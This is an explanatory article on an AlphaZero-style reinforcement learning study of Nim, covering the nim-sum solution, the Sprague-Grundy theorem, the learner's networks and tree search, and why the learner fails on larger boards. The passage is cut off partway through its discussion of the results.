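# AlphaZero-style reinforcement learning on Nim and other impartial games

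## Nim, its exact solution, and the question the study asked

Nim is a two-player game played with a few heaps of counters and no luck. The players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have had a complete solution since 1901, a short calculation on the heap sizes that finds who is winning in any position and with which move.

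In March 2026 the journal *Machine Learning* published "Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning", by Bei Zhou of Imperial College London and Søren Riis of Queen Mary University of London. They trained a program on Nim using the method of AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. With five heaps, the program learned to identify the winning player in about 90 percent of positions. With six heaps, it did so in just over 60 percent. With seven, it did so in about 50 percent, and the moves it favoured before searching ahead were hardly better than random. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn from examples.

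The two authors posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv in May 2022 and a sixth in January 2026. The journal version of March 2026 has the DOI 10.1007/s10994-026-06996-1.

### The rules and the starting boards

Charles Bouton, a mathematician at Harvard, solved the game and named it in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (Bouton, 1901). Students at several American colleges were already playing forms of it. Bouton, who had taken his doctorate in Leipzig, did not explain the name. Nowakowski (2009), in *The History of Combinatorial Game Theory*, thinks it probably comes from the German *nimm*, "take".

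On each turn, a player chooses one heap and removes at least one counter from it, up to the whole heap. Bouton also analyzed a version in which the player who takes the last counter loses. The winning strategy for that version differs only slightly, at the very end of the game. Zhou and Riis used the version in which the player who takes the last counter wins.

The study's five-heap game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, written [1,3,5,7,9]. The six-heap game adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also adds a heap of 13. These games are small enough for a desktop computer to store the right answer for every position. A heap that starts with nine counters can have any of ten sizes, from nine down to zero, so the five-heap board has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 possible positions. The six-heap board has 46,080 and the seven-heap board has 645,120.

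### Impartial games, and positions won or lost

Nim is an *impartial* game, which means that both players have the same legal moves from any position. Chess and Go are *partisan* (many mathematicians write "partizan"), because each player may play only their own color. In an impartial game neither player has a side of their own, so a position can be analyzed from the board alone, without knowing which player is to move.

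That leaves two kinds of position. In a *winning position* the player to move can force a win, whoever that player is, and in a *losing position* the opponent can. The mathematical literature calls these N-positions and P-positions, because the next player wins in the first kind and the previous player wins in the second. Nowakowski points out that partisan games have two more kinds, in which one particular player can win no matter who starts.

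Given enough time, a player can classify any Nim position as winning or losing by working backwards from the empty board. The empty board is a losing position for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. Any other position is winning if at least one move leads to a losing position, and losing if every move leads to a winning one. Two equal heaps are always a losing position, because the second player can answer each move by taking the same number of counters from the other heap, and so takes the last counter.

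This procedure works for any finite impartial game, but it requires going through the positions one by one. Bouton found a way to avoid this for Nim.

### The nim-sum

Written in binary, each heap size is a sum of distinct powers of two: 5 is 4 + 1, or 101, and 7 is 4 + 2 + 1, or 111. The *nim-sum* of a position is the binary number we get by lining up the heap sizes by place value and adding each column without carrying. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and a column with an even number gives 0. This operation is bitwise exclusive or (XOR), usually written ⊕. A position is losing if its nim-sum is zero and winning otherwise.

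Here is the calculation for the study's five-heap starting board:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Digit of the nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. It is not zero, so the player who moves first can win.

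To win, that player has to leave a position whose nim-sum is zero. Suppose the move is in a heap of size *h*. The other heaps stay as they are, and the total comes to zero only if *h* shrinks to exactly *h* ⊕ 9. For the five heaps in turn, the required new sizes are:

- 1 ⊕ 9 = 8
- 3 ⊕ 9 = 10
- 5 ⊕ 9 = 12
- 7 ⊕ 9 = 14
- 9 ⊕ 9 = 0

A move can only make a heap smaller, which rules out the first four. The heap of nine must go to zero, so removing all nine counters is the only winning move out of 25 legal ones.

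From [1,3,5,7], the opponent might take four counters from the heap of seven, leaving [1,3,5,3]. The two 3s cancel, and 1 ⊕ 5 = 4, so the first player replies by cutting the heap of five to 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The board is now [1,3,1,3], two matching pairs, and the first player can win by copying every move the opponent makes.

Missing the winning move by a single counter turns a won game into a lost one. If the first player takes eight counters from the heap of nine instead of all nine, the position is [1,3,5,7,1], with nim-sum 1. The opponent now has five winning replies, since taking one counter from any of the five heaps brings the nim-sum back to zero.

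### Why the rule works

The proof is short and has two halves. Bouton wrote it out for three heaps, calling a position with nim-sum zero a "safe combination", and remarked that it extended directly to any number of heaps.

First, every move from a position with nim-sum zero makes the nim-sum nonzero. A move changes the size of exactly one heap, so at least one binary digit of that heap's size changes. The number of 1s in that digit's column goes up or down by one, from even to odd, so the nim-sum now has a 1 in that column.

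Second, from any position with a nonzero nim-sum *s*, some move makes the nim-sum zero. The column of the leftmost 1 in *s* contains an odd number of 1s, so some heap *h* has a 1 in that place. The player can change that heap to *h* ⊕ *s*. The leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, which makes the number smaller whatever happens to the digits on its right, because a power of two is larger than the sum of all smaller powers of two (8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1). So the change is a legal removal of counters. The new nim-sum is *s* ⊕ *s*, which is zero.

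After a player leaves a nim-sum of zero, any reply makes it nonzero, and the player can then return it to zero. The counters eventually run out, and the empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes the last counter.

Bouton's example starts from heaps of 9, 5 and 12, a safe combination. The opponent takes two counters from the heap of nine, leaving 7, 5 and 12. Since 7 ⊕ 5 = 2, the winning reply is to take ten counters from the heap of twelve, leaving two.

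The second half of the proof also implies that a winning position in Nim always has an odd number of winning moves. Each heap with a 1 in the leading column of the nim-sum supplies exactly one winning move, the other heaps supply none, and an odd number of heaps have a 1 in that column. The three starting boards have one, three and three winning moves.

| Starting board | Nim-sum | Legal first moves | Winning first moves |
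|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,5,7,9] | 9 | 25 | 9 from the heap of 9 |
| [1,3,5,7,9,11] | 2 | 36 | 2 from the heap of 3, 7 or 11 |
| [1,3,5,7,9,11,13] | 15 | 49 | 3 from the 9, 7 from the 11, or 11 from the 13 |

(For the seven-heap board, the preprint by Zhou and Riis lists the removal of seven counters from the heap of nine as a winning move. That is a slip: it leaves a nim-sum of 4. The winning removal from that heap is three.)

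### Parity

The *parity function* takes a string of bits (0s and 1s) and returns 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 10110 has parity 1 and 10010 has parity 0. Adding a column of bits without carrying gives the parity of that column, so each binary digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column. Finding the nim-sum of the five-heap board therefore means solving four small parity problems, one for each power of two. The units digit is 1 if the total number of counters on the table is odd and 0 if it is even.

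In some positions, parity alone determines the winner. With a hundred heaps of one counter each, for example, every move removes exactly one heap, so the player to move wins if the number of remaining heaps is odd. Adding or removing a single heap changes the winner.

This sensitivity distinguishes parity from the judgements that work well in chess. A chess player who is a queen ahead is usually winning, and still is if a pawn in the corner stands one square further up. Most features of a chess position slightly favour one side. A single bit has no such tendency in parity because its effect depends on all the other bits, which is why parity is difficult for a network to learn from examples.

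### The Sprague-Grundy theorem

In the 1930s, about three decades after Bouton solved Nim, Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy independently showed that his solution extends beyond Nim. In any impartial game that must end after finitely many moves and in which a player who cannot move loses, every position is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's *Grundy value*.

Many games break up into separate parts, and at each turn a player picks one part and moves in it. In Nim, each heap is a part. Two positions are equivalent if replacing one with the other, as a part of any larger game, never changes who wins.

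The Grundy value comes from a recursion. Write *mex* for the "minimum excluded value" of a set of numbers, the smallest whole number from 0 upwards that is missing from the set. The mex of {0, 1, 3} is 2, and the mex of the empty set is 0. Then

*g*(position) = mex of the values *g* of all positions one move away.

A position is losing exactly when its value is zero, and the value of a game made of several parts is the nim-sum of its parts' values.

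In a simple example, a player may remove at most two counters from a heap on each turn. An empty heap has no moves, so its value is 0. From a heap of one, the only move is to the empty heap, so the value is the mex of {0}, which is 1. From a heap of two, a player can reach values 0 and 1, so the value is 2. From a heap of three, a player can reach values 1 and 2. The smallest missing number is 0, so the heap is a losing position. The values then repeat in the cycle 0, 1, 2. If a heap of four (value 1) is placed beside a heap of five (value 2), the nim-sum is 1 ⊕ 2 = 3, so the player to move can win, for instance by taking one counter from the five to leave two equal heaps.

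The mex works because it gives a position the same useful moves as a Nim heap of that size. From a Nim heap of size 3, a player can move to 0, 1 or 2 but cannot stay at 3. Likewise, from a position whose mex is 3, a player can move to positions of value 0, 1 or 2 but not to another of value 3. There may also be moves to higher values, which a Nim heap lacks, but these gain nothing because the opponent can undo the increase. For example, if a player moves to a position of value 5, the opponent can always move back to one of value 3.

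The sixth arXiv version of the study prints "max" in this formula where "mex" is meant. With "max", a position without moves would have value zero and every other position would take the largest value reachable from it, so every position in every game would have value zero and count as lost for the player to move.

The theorem gives Nim its special place among impartial games, but some of them are still hard to solve. Nowakowski notes that finding the equivalent Nim position is "non-trivial". In Grundy's game, where the only move is to split a heap into two unequal ones, nobody has found a regular pattern in the values, despite calculations for heaps of many billions of objects. How far a learner's trouble with Nim carries over to other impartial games is therefore a separate question.

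### Why test a learner on a solved game

Chess has no known complete solution, so researchers measure a program that learns chess by its results against other programs, and it can win many games while misjudging rare positions. In Nim, researchers can use the nim-sum to mark every move in every position right or wrong, including positions that never came up in the program's own games.

Zhou and Riis use this to separate two levels of mastery that match results don't distinguish: winning from the standard starting position and playing the best move from every legal one. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis describes programs "becoming competitive while missing optimal moves across many positions". Zhou and Riis asked whether a learner given only the rules, and then only its own games, will arrive at the nim-sum or at anything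 that plays as well. They wanted to find where learning breaks down and why, not to prove that AlphaZero's method can never succeed.

Nim's exact solution still has to be interpreted with some care, because few positions are losing. On the five-heap board, the first four heaps have 384 possible combinations of sizes. Each combination has a nim-sum of at most 7, and exactly one size of the fifth heap cancels it. So 384 of the 3,840 positions are losing, or one in ten. The same kind of count gives 3,456 losing positions with six heaps (7.5 percent) and 41,472 with seven (6.4 percent).

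A program that called every position a win would therefore be right on 90 percent of the five-heap positions without knowing anything about Nim. The trained program also scored 90 percent when Zhou and Riis tested its judgement on all 3,840 of these positions. The match does not prove that the program had learned to answer "win" almost everywhere, but the score alone is no evidence that it had learned the nim-sum either. On seven heaps, always answering "win" would be right on about 94 percent of randomly drawn positions, while the trained program was right on about 50 percent. Choosing a move is a stricter test, at least at the start of the game, where a player picking at random finds a winning move once in 25 tries on the five-heap board, once in 12 on the six-heap board and about once in 16 on the seven-heap board.

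## How the AlphaZero-style learner for Nim was built

AlphaZero combines a policy network, a value network and a tree search. The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, called the move's *prior*, before any search. The *value network* estimates who will win, on a scale from -1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (the player to move wins). *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) uses both networks to look ahead. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, and the open-source imitations lacked some of the measurements that Zhou and Riis wanted, so they wrote their own version for Nim.

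The program has only the rules of the game built in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, lists the three places where AlphaZero uses the rules: working out the position after a move, finding the legal moves, and recognizing the end of the game. For Nim, the rules let the program detect when the board is empty and determine who has won, but they don't include the nim-sum.

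### One cycle of training

Training begins with random network weights. The program plays a batch of games against itself, running a search before every move. Each position from those games becomes a training example with two targets, one for each network.

The policy network is trained to match the share of simulations that the search gave each move. If the search used 30 of its 50 simulations on one move and 10 on each of two others, the targets are 60, 20 and 20 percent. These shares are usually better than the priors the search started from, because they take into account what follows each move, so training on them improves the next set of priors.

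The value network's target for each position is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and -1 if that player lost. The retrained networks then play the next batch of games, and the cycle repeats.

In AlphaZero, a single network with two outputs does both jobs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it to minimize one quantity:

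(*z* - *v*)² - Σ *π*(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the game's result and *v* the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes wrong predictions. In the second term, *π*(*a*) is the share of the search that went to move *a* and *p*(*a*) is the network's prior for it. The sum runs over all moves, and the term is smallest when the two distributions match. The third term discourages large weights *θ*. The latest network always plays the next games, whereas AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, switched to a new network only when the new one won 55 percent of its games against the old one.

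The policy network learns from the search, and the value network learns from games whose moves the search chose, so neither target comes from a teacher who knows the game. The search in turn uses both networks to choose which moves to explore. When one part improves, the others get better data. *Impartial Games* (2022), an earlier version of the preprint by Zhou and Riis, also describes a "vicious cycle" in which a poor policy misdirects the search, which then gives the policy little to learn from. Zhou and Riis write that the search can do worse than brute force if the policy favours losing moves on a large enough board.

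### Why early results are often wrong

The value network has to learn who would win with perfect play, but it is trained on the results of games between imperfect players. Early in training, those results can be only weakly related to who would win with perfect play.

When both players move at random in Nim with a single heap of two or more counters, the results contain no information about who should have won. The player to move can win by taking everything, but under random play that player wins exactly half the time, whatever the size of the heap. From a heap of two, the player either takes both counters and wins or takes one and loses, and the same average of one half carries over to every larger heap.

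Every mistake in Nim gives the other player a winning position, so a position's label is correct only if the players make an even number of mistakes from that position to the end of the game. For example, if the first player on the five-heap board leaves one counter in the heap of nine, a random opponent makes one of the five winning replies only 29 percent of the time. Otherwise the first player is winning again, and the advantage may switch several more times.

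Labels become reliable from the end of the game backwards. With one counter left, the player to move always wins, so that label is never wrong. Short searches can also play out small endings completely. Once the program plays these endings correctly, the results of games that reach them become informative about the positions just before, and so on towards the opening. This progress depends on the networks retaining what they learned about later positions. Zhou and Riis regard wrong labels as one of the obstacles to learning parity.

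### One simulation of the search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. It grows the tree by one position per simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases, here adapted from MuZero to a game with known rules:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows moves through the positions already in the tree, picking each move by a formula, until it reaches a position that is not yet there.
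2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move, and the policy network supplies the priors.
3. *Evaluation.* The value network estimates who will win from the new position. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. *Backup.* The program carries this value back along the path to the root. It adds one to the visit count of every move on the path and updates that move's average value, reversing the sign at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

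When a move with *n* visits and an average value of *Q* receives a new value *v*, its average becomes (*nQ* + *v*) / (*n* + 1).

Traditional chess programs instead use alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side picks its best move and passes a single evaluation up the tree. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks better, because the networks' errors tend to cancel out over a large set of positions, while alpha-beta search carries the largest error to the top. The averages approach the result of perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but with 50 or 100 simulations, the outcome depends heavily on which moves the search tries.

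### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, the program picks the move *a* with the highest score *Q*(*a*) + *U*(*a*). The first part is the move's average value so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior and few visits:

*U*(*a*) = *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*C* = *c*₁ + ln((*N* + *c*₂ + 1) / *c*₂)

*P*(*a*) is the move's prior, *n*(*a*) is its visit count, and *N* is the total visit count for all moves from that position. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it.

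Zhou and Riis give *c*₁ = 0.25 and *c*₂ = 19,652. Because *c*₂ is so large, the logarithm barely affects *C* in a short search, adding only 0.005 after 100 visits.

The Nim paper credits MuZero for the formula, but the MuZero paper has *c*₁ = 1.25, not 0.25, with the same *c*₂, and says that its constants for board games are AlphaZero's. Both the earlier version of the Nim preprint and the sixth have 0.25, so if it is a misprint, it wasn't corrected in revision. If the program really used 0.25, its exploration bonus was about a fifth of MuZero's, or about a tenth relative to the range of values, which is 0 to 1 for MuZero in board games and -1 to 1 for the Nim program.

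### How the search can pass over a winning move

A small made-up example shows what a low prior does. Suppose the policy network gives a losing move, A, a prior of 97 percent and the only winning move, B, a prior of 0.2 percent. The value network is slightly too optimistic about A, whose average value is 0.1. All 49 simulations so far have gone to A, and an untried move starts with a *Q* of zero. Leaving the other moves aside, the scores for the fiftieth simulation are:

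| Move | Prior | Visits | *Q* | *U* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (loses) | 97% | 49 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.134 |
| B (wins) | 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The fiftieth simulation also goes to A. If A's average stayed at 0.1, the search would first try B after about 8,000 simulations. With *c*₁ = 1.25, it would take about 2,200, still far more than the 50 that the program ran on five heaps. The policy network's next target gives all the weight to A and none to B, so training lowers B's prior further.

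The trained policy network shows a related failure on the board [1,3,5,5,9], a position from the study. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, but the network put 97.4 percent of its probability on taking eight, which loses. By Zhou and Riis's figures, the search had visited the winning move once after 65,536 simulations and about nine times after more than four million.

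They blame the policy network for misleading the search. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the value network correctly rated the position after taking eight at -0.99, which is low enough to steer the search to other moves. The search tried the winning move once, then didn't try it again for tens of thousands of simulations. The value network had probably misjudged the position after that move too, and the move's low prior made the search unlikely to return to it.

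### Noise and temperature

AlphaZero has two devices to keep its self-play games varied, and the Nim program uses both.

The first is random noise in the priors at the root of the tree. Before each search, the program replaces every prior *P*(*a*) with

0.75 × *P*(*a*) + 0.25 × *η*(*a*)

where the numbers *η*(*a*) are a random set of probabilities that add up to 1. The program draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating such sets, with parameter 0.35. At that setting, most of the noise usually lands on a few moves, and different moves benefit in different searches.

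On the five-heap opening board, which has 25 legal moves, the noise raises a prior of 0.2 percent to 1.15 percent on average. That would still be too low for the search to try move B in the example above. B would need to receive more than about a quarter of the noise in a single draw, which happens in roughly one search in eighty.

AlphaZero's Dirichlet noise parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with smaller values for games with more legal moves. (The Nim preprint misprints the Go value as 0.003.) Zhou and Riis wrote that 0.5 would be right for Nim in theory but that 0.35 worked better in practice.

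The second device is the *temperature*, *τ*, which controls how the program turns visit counts into a move. The program chooses move *a* with probability proportional to *n*(*a*)^(1/*τ*). For the first three moves of a game, *τ* is 1, so a move with 60 percent of the visits has a 60 percent chance of being played. From the fourth move on, *τ* is 0, so the program always plays the most visited move. Random games on these boards last 10 to 16 moves on average, so the sampled opening moves make up a fair part of each game.

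When Zhou and Riis tested the trained program, they switched off the noise and set the temperature to 0 throughout.

### The network and its input

The Nim program reads a position as a row of symbols. A 1 stands for a counter still on the board, a 0 for a removed counter, and a -1 separates neighbouring heaps. A board with heaps of one and three starts as 1, -1, 1, 1, 1. Removing a counter from the second heap changes one of the last three 1s to a 0.

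Heap sizes therefore appear as tallies, not as binary numbers, and the network receives no indication that binary numbers matter. To compute the nim-sum from this input, it would have to count each heap, convert the counts to binary and find the parity of each column.

The row goes into a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) layer with 128 units. An LSTM is a network designed for sequences, and it updates an internal memory as it reads each symbol. Zhou and Riis chose it because it can represent parity exactly with a single bit of memory that flips at every 1, though training won't necessarily find that solution.

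The policy and value outputs share the layer. The policy output has one number for every combination of heap and number of counters to remove. The program rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining numbers into probabilities. The value output is a single number between -1 and 1. Zhou and Riis found that a larger network performed worse and tended to make training unstable, so they kept 128 units for all three boards.

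| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols in the input | 29 | 41 | 55 |
| Possible moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Average length of a random game, in moves | 10 | 13 | 16 |

They used more simulations on larger boards so that a lack of search would not limit the program's performance. This gave about two simulations per legal move on the opening board in all three games.

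### The training budget beside AlphaZero's

Each batch of training data came from 100 self-play games, and training ran for about 500 iterations. If every iteration used one new batch, the program played about 50,000 games on each board. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

| | Nim program | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move in training | 50, 60 or 100 | 800 |
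| Self-play games | about 50,000 per board | 21 to 44 million per game |
| Network | one LSTM layer of 128 units | 20 residual blocks with 256 filters |
| Positions in the input | the current one | the last eight |
| Exploration constant *c*₁ | 0.25 (as printed) | 1.25 |
| Noise parameter | 0.35 | 0.3, 0.15 and 0.03 |
| Hardware | 8 CPUs and 1 GPU | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for training |

A residual block is a group of layers whose input is added back to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. By a rough count, AlphaZero's 20 blocks contain about 24 million adjustable weights, compared with 100,000 or fewer in the Nim network. AlphaZero's network detects patterns among neighbouring squares, which suits a fixed grid but has no obvious counterpart in a row of heaps. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, and one trained on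 shogi cannot play Go well. Zhou and Riis likewise trained a separate network for each Nim board.

Measured per legal move, the gap in search is smaller for some games. AlphaZero's 800 simulations amount to 40 for each of the 20 legal first moves in chess, but about two for each of the 362 in Go, which is similar to Nim. Very few simulations can also be enough for learning in some settings. The MuZero paper reports that MuZero learned to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man effectively with six simulations per move, fewer than the eight actions available, though it did much better with more.

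The computing times are hard to compare. AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 on shogi and 34 on Go, using thousands of specialized chips (TPUs). The seven-heap Nim run took about 200 hours on much more modest hardware, and part of that time went into calculating Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. After every iteration, Zhou and Riis matched the new version of the program against all the versions they had saved, which comes to nearly 125,000 pairings over 500 iterations. The account sagebei, which published their earlier code repository, advises users in its notes to switch the ratings off unless they need them.

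Nim also has far fewer positions than chess or Go, so 50,000 games cover a larger share of them. If the games were as long as random ones, they would contain about 500,000 positions on five heaps, or 130 for every position that can occur. That ratio falls to 14 on six heaps and 1.2 on seven. Even if the visits on seven heaps were spread uniformly at random, they would miss more than a quarter of the 645,120 positions.

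## What the learner achieved on five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis define two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, and an *expert* plays the best move in every position that can legally arise.

The definitions of champion and expert follow an older distinction between weak and strong solutions of a game. A weak solution is a strategy that secures the best result from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the best move in every position. *Impartial Games* compares a champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but who can always force the fight onto the savanna. Zhou and Riis suspect, but don't prove, that in some games nobody can become a champion without also becoming an expert, because the winning side can't keep the opponent from reaching unfamiliar positions.

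### A board where one move is enough

Their clearest example is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one, written [2,1,...,1]. With 100 heaps of one, the 1s cancel, so the nim-sum is 2, and the only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two. The opponent then faces a hundred heaps of one and loses, because the number of heaps is even. Neither player has a real choice after that first move, so a program can become a champion on this board by memorizing a single move.

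An expert has to play correctly when the heap of two is still there but some of the other heaps are gone. The winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters left is even, and just one if it is odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such positions, and choosing correctly in each requires computing the parity of a 100-bit string. A program that has learned the opening gets almost no practice at this, because the heap of two disappears on the first move. Zhou and Riis therefore expect that a champion on this board would not be an expert.

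The study's main boards differ in the same way, though less sharply. On five heaps, the winning opening removes the heap of nine and leaves [1,3,5,7], from which only 384 of the board's 3,840 positions can arise. On six heaps, the winning opening that leaves the fewest reachable positions takes two counters from the heap of three, after which 23,040 of the 46,080 positions can arise. On seven heaps, it takes eleven from the heap of thirteen, after which 138,240 of 645,120 can arise.

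Going from five heaps to six multiplies the number of positions by 12, but the number a champion has to master by 60. This quirk of the starting positions may account for some of the drop in performance.

### Progress towards champion level

Zhou and Riis tracked progress towards champion level with Elo ratings, calculated from matches between each new version of the program and its saved predecessors. The Elo system predicts a player's chance of winning from the difference between two ratings:

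*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(opponent) - *R*(player)) / 400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score *E* of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 0.91. A win raises the player's rating by *K*(1 - *E*), so beating a stronger opponent earns more points, and a loss lowers it by *K* × *E*. The factor *K* sets how fast ratings change. Zhou and Riis used 32 for versions that had already played more than 20 times and 16 for the rest, reasoning that later results reflect a version's strength more accurately. Chess organizations usually do the reverse and give newcomers the larger *K*.

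On five heaps, the rating climbed quickly from the start of training. On six heaps it climbed more slowly, and on seven it stopped rising after about 420 of the 500 iterations.

These curves show whether the program was getting better at beating its earlier versions, but not how close it came to perfect play. A version can gain points by exploiting earlier versions' mistakes even if it makes plenty of its own, and ratings from different boards can't be compared directly. A flat curve could mean either that the program had stopped improving or that it already played perfectly. On seven heaps, the other measurements rule out perfect play.

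A more direct test of a champion would be to let it move first against an opponent that uses the nim-sum. The first player can force a win from all three starting boards, so a champion would win every game, and a single loss would mean the learner had made a mistake.

### Choosing a move

To measure expert play, Zhou and Riis looked at the two networks without any search. For the policy network, they checked whether the move with the highest prior was one of the winning moves given by the nim-sum. They compared the result with that of a random policy. (Ars Technica reported on March 13, 2026 that the researchers had swapped a random policy into the trained system, but it was only a baseline for comparison.)

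The trained policy beat the random policy by a wide margin on five heaps. The margin was smaller on six heaps, and on seven the two policies performed almost the same. Even on five heaps, the trained policy was far from expert level. A version of the learner that used lookup tables instead of networks reached about 80 percent accuracy, roughly double that of the policy network.

Counting the moves available in winning positions gives a sense of how hard the test is. Each winning move leads to a losing position, so we can count winning moves backwards by listing every way to add counters to one heap of a losing position without exceeding the starting board. On five heaps, there are 5,184 winning moves across 3,456 winning positions.

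| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of legal moves in a winning position | 12.6 | 18.2 | 24.6 |
| Average number of those moves that win | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Winning moves as a share of all legal moves | 12% | 9% | 7% |

A larger board adds many more losing moves but hardly any more winning ones. If every position counts equally, a random policy does slightly better than the last row indicates, because positions near the end of the game have few moves.

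### Judging who is winning

Zhou and Riis counted the value network's prediction as correct if it was positive in a winning position or negative in a losing one. They tested every position on five heaps, and accuracy rose throughout training to 90 percent. On the two larger boards they tested 10,000 positions drawn at random, and accuracy passed 60 percent on six heaps and stayed around 50 percent on seven.

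Accuracy is a misleading measure here because losing positions are rare, as the earlier count for the five-heap board showed. The apparent smooth decline in these scores from good to useless may therefore be misleading too.

With six heaps, a position is losing if the sixth heap equals the nim-sum of the first five, which have 3,840 possible combinations. In 3,072 of these, the fifth heap has at most seven counters, so the nim-sum is at most 7 and one size of the sixth heap always equals it. In the other 768, the nim-sum is spread evenly over 8 to 15. The sixth heap has at most 11 counters, so it can equal the nim-sum in only half of these, or 384. The total is 3,072 + 384 = 3,456 losing positions.

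With seven heaps, the first six have 46,080 combinations. In 27,648 of them, the nim-sum is at most 7, and the last heap can always cancel it. In the other 18,432, the nim-sum is spread evenly from 8 to 15. The last heap can cancel 8 through 13, which covers three-quarters of these, or 13,824. It can therefore cancel the nim-sum in 41,472 combinations.

| | Five heaps | Six heaps | Seven heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
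| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Losing positions | 384 | 3,456 | 41,472 |
| Share that are losing | 10% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Score for always answering "winning" | 90% | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Trained value network | about 90% | above 60% | near 50% |

The meaning of the last row depends on whether the test sets for the larger boards contained equal numbers of winning and losing positions. The five-heap set did not, since it contained every position once. For the other two, *Impartial Games* specifies only "10,000 randomly sampled board positions", and the notes in its code repository don't describe the sampling. The phrase most naturally means that every position was equally likely to be chosen.

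On that reading, both larger networks scored far below a program that always answers "winning". The seven-heap network was right on 50 percent of the sample. Losing positions make up only 6.4 percent of the sample, so even if the network misjudged every one of them, it must also have rated at least 47 percent of the winning positions as lost. A network with no knowledge of Nim could match the six-heap score of 60 percent by giving positive values to 62 percent of positions, chosen without regard to who was winning.

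If the test sets for six and seven heaps contained equal numbers of winning and losing positions, always answering "winning" would score 50 percent on them, and the six-heap network's 60 percent would reflect some real but weak ability to tell the two apart. But the five-heap score would then not be comparable with the others. A program that always answered "winning" would score 90, 50 and 50 percent on five, six and seven heaps, close to the trained networks' 90, 60 and 50.

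### Why a network might score 50 percent

The training data probably explains why a trained network could do so much worse than a constant answer. The players in a self-play game take turns, so the value network's labels alternate between 1 and -1, and about half of them are -1 however well the program plays.

With perfect play, those labels are also correct, so every second position in a game is losing. Only one in ten to one in sixteen of all possible positions is losing, so the games and the test set are very different samples of positions.

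A network that has learned nothing from such data does best by predicting the average label, which is close to zero. Its output then falls slightly above or below zero by chance. Zhou and Riis graded only the sign, so such a network would score about 50 percent on any test set, balanced or not. The values they report for the seven-heap opening are consistent with this, running from -0.02 to 0.003 for the four moves with the highest priors. The finding that the seven-heap network could not judge positions therefore holds despite the doubt about the test set.

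The five-heap score is harder to interpret, because many different mixtures of errors give an accuracy of 90 percent. That accuracy means 384 errors, which is also the number of losing positions, so a network that rated every position as winning would get the same score. This network can't have done that, because it correctly rates [1,3,5,7] as lost for the player to move. If it recognized, for example, 80 percent of the losing positions, it would miss 77 of them, and the other 307 errors would be winning positions that it rated as lost. Half of the positions it rated as lost would then be winning.

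A winning move has to leave the opponent in one of the rare losing positions, so a program that can't recognize those positions can't find winning moves, however high its overall accuracy. Separate accuracy scores for winning and losing positions would show whether the trained models can recognize the losing ones. Anyone could compute these scores, because the models are public.

### The opening positions on five and six heaps

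Zhou and Riis also printed the networks' outputs for individual positions. Their results for the smaller opening boards look like those of a champion.

On [1,3,5,7,9], the policy network gave 97.9 percent of its probability to the only winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. The value network rated the resulting position at 0.97 for the player who made that move. The next most likely move, taking the single counter from the first heap, had a prior of 1.9 percent and a value of -0.89. The other 23 legal moves shared the remaining 0.2 percent, and the search never tried any of them in 10,000 simulations.

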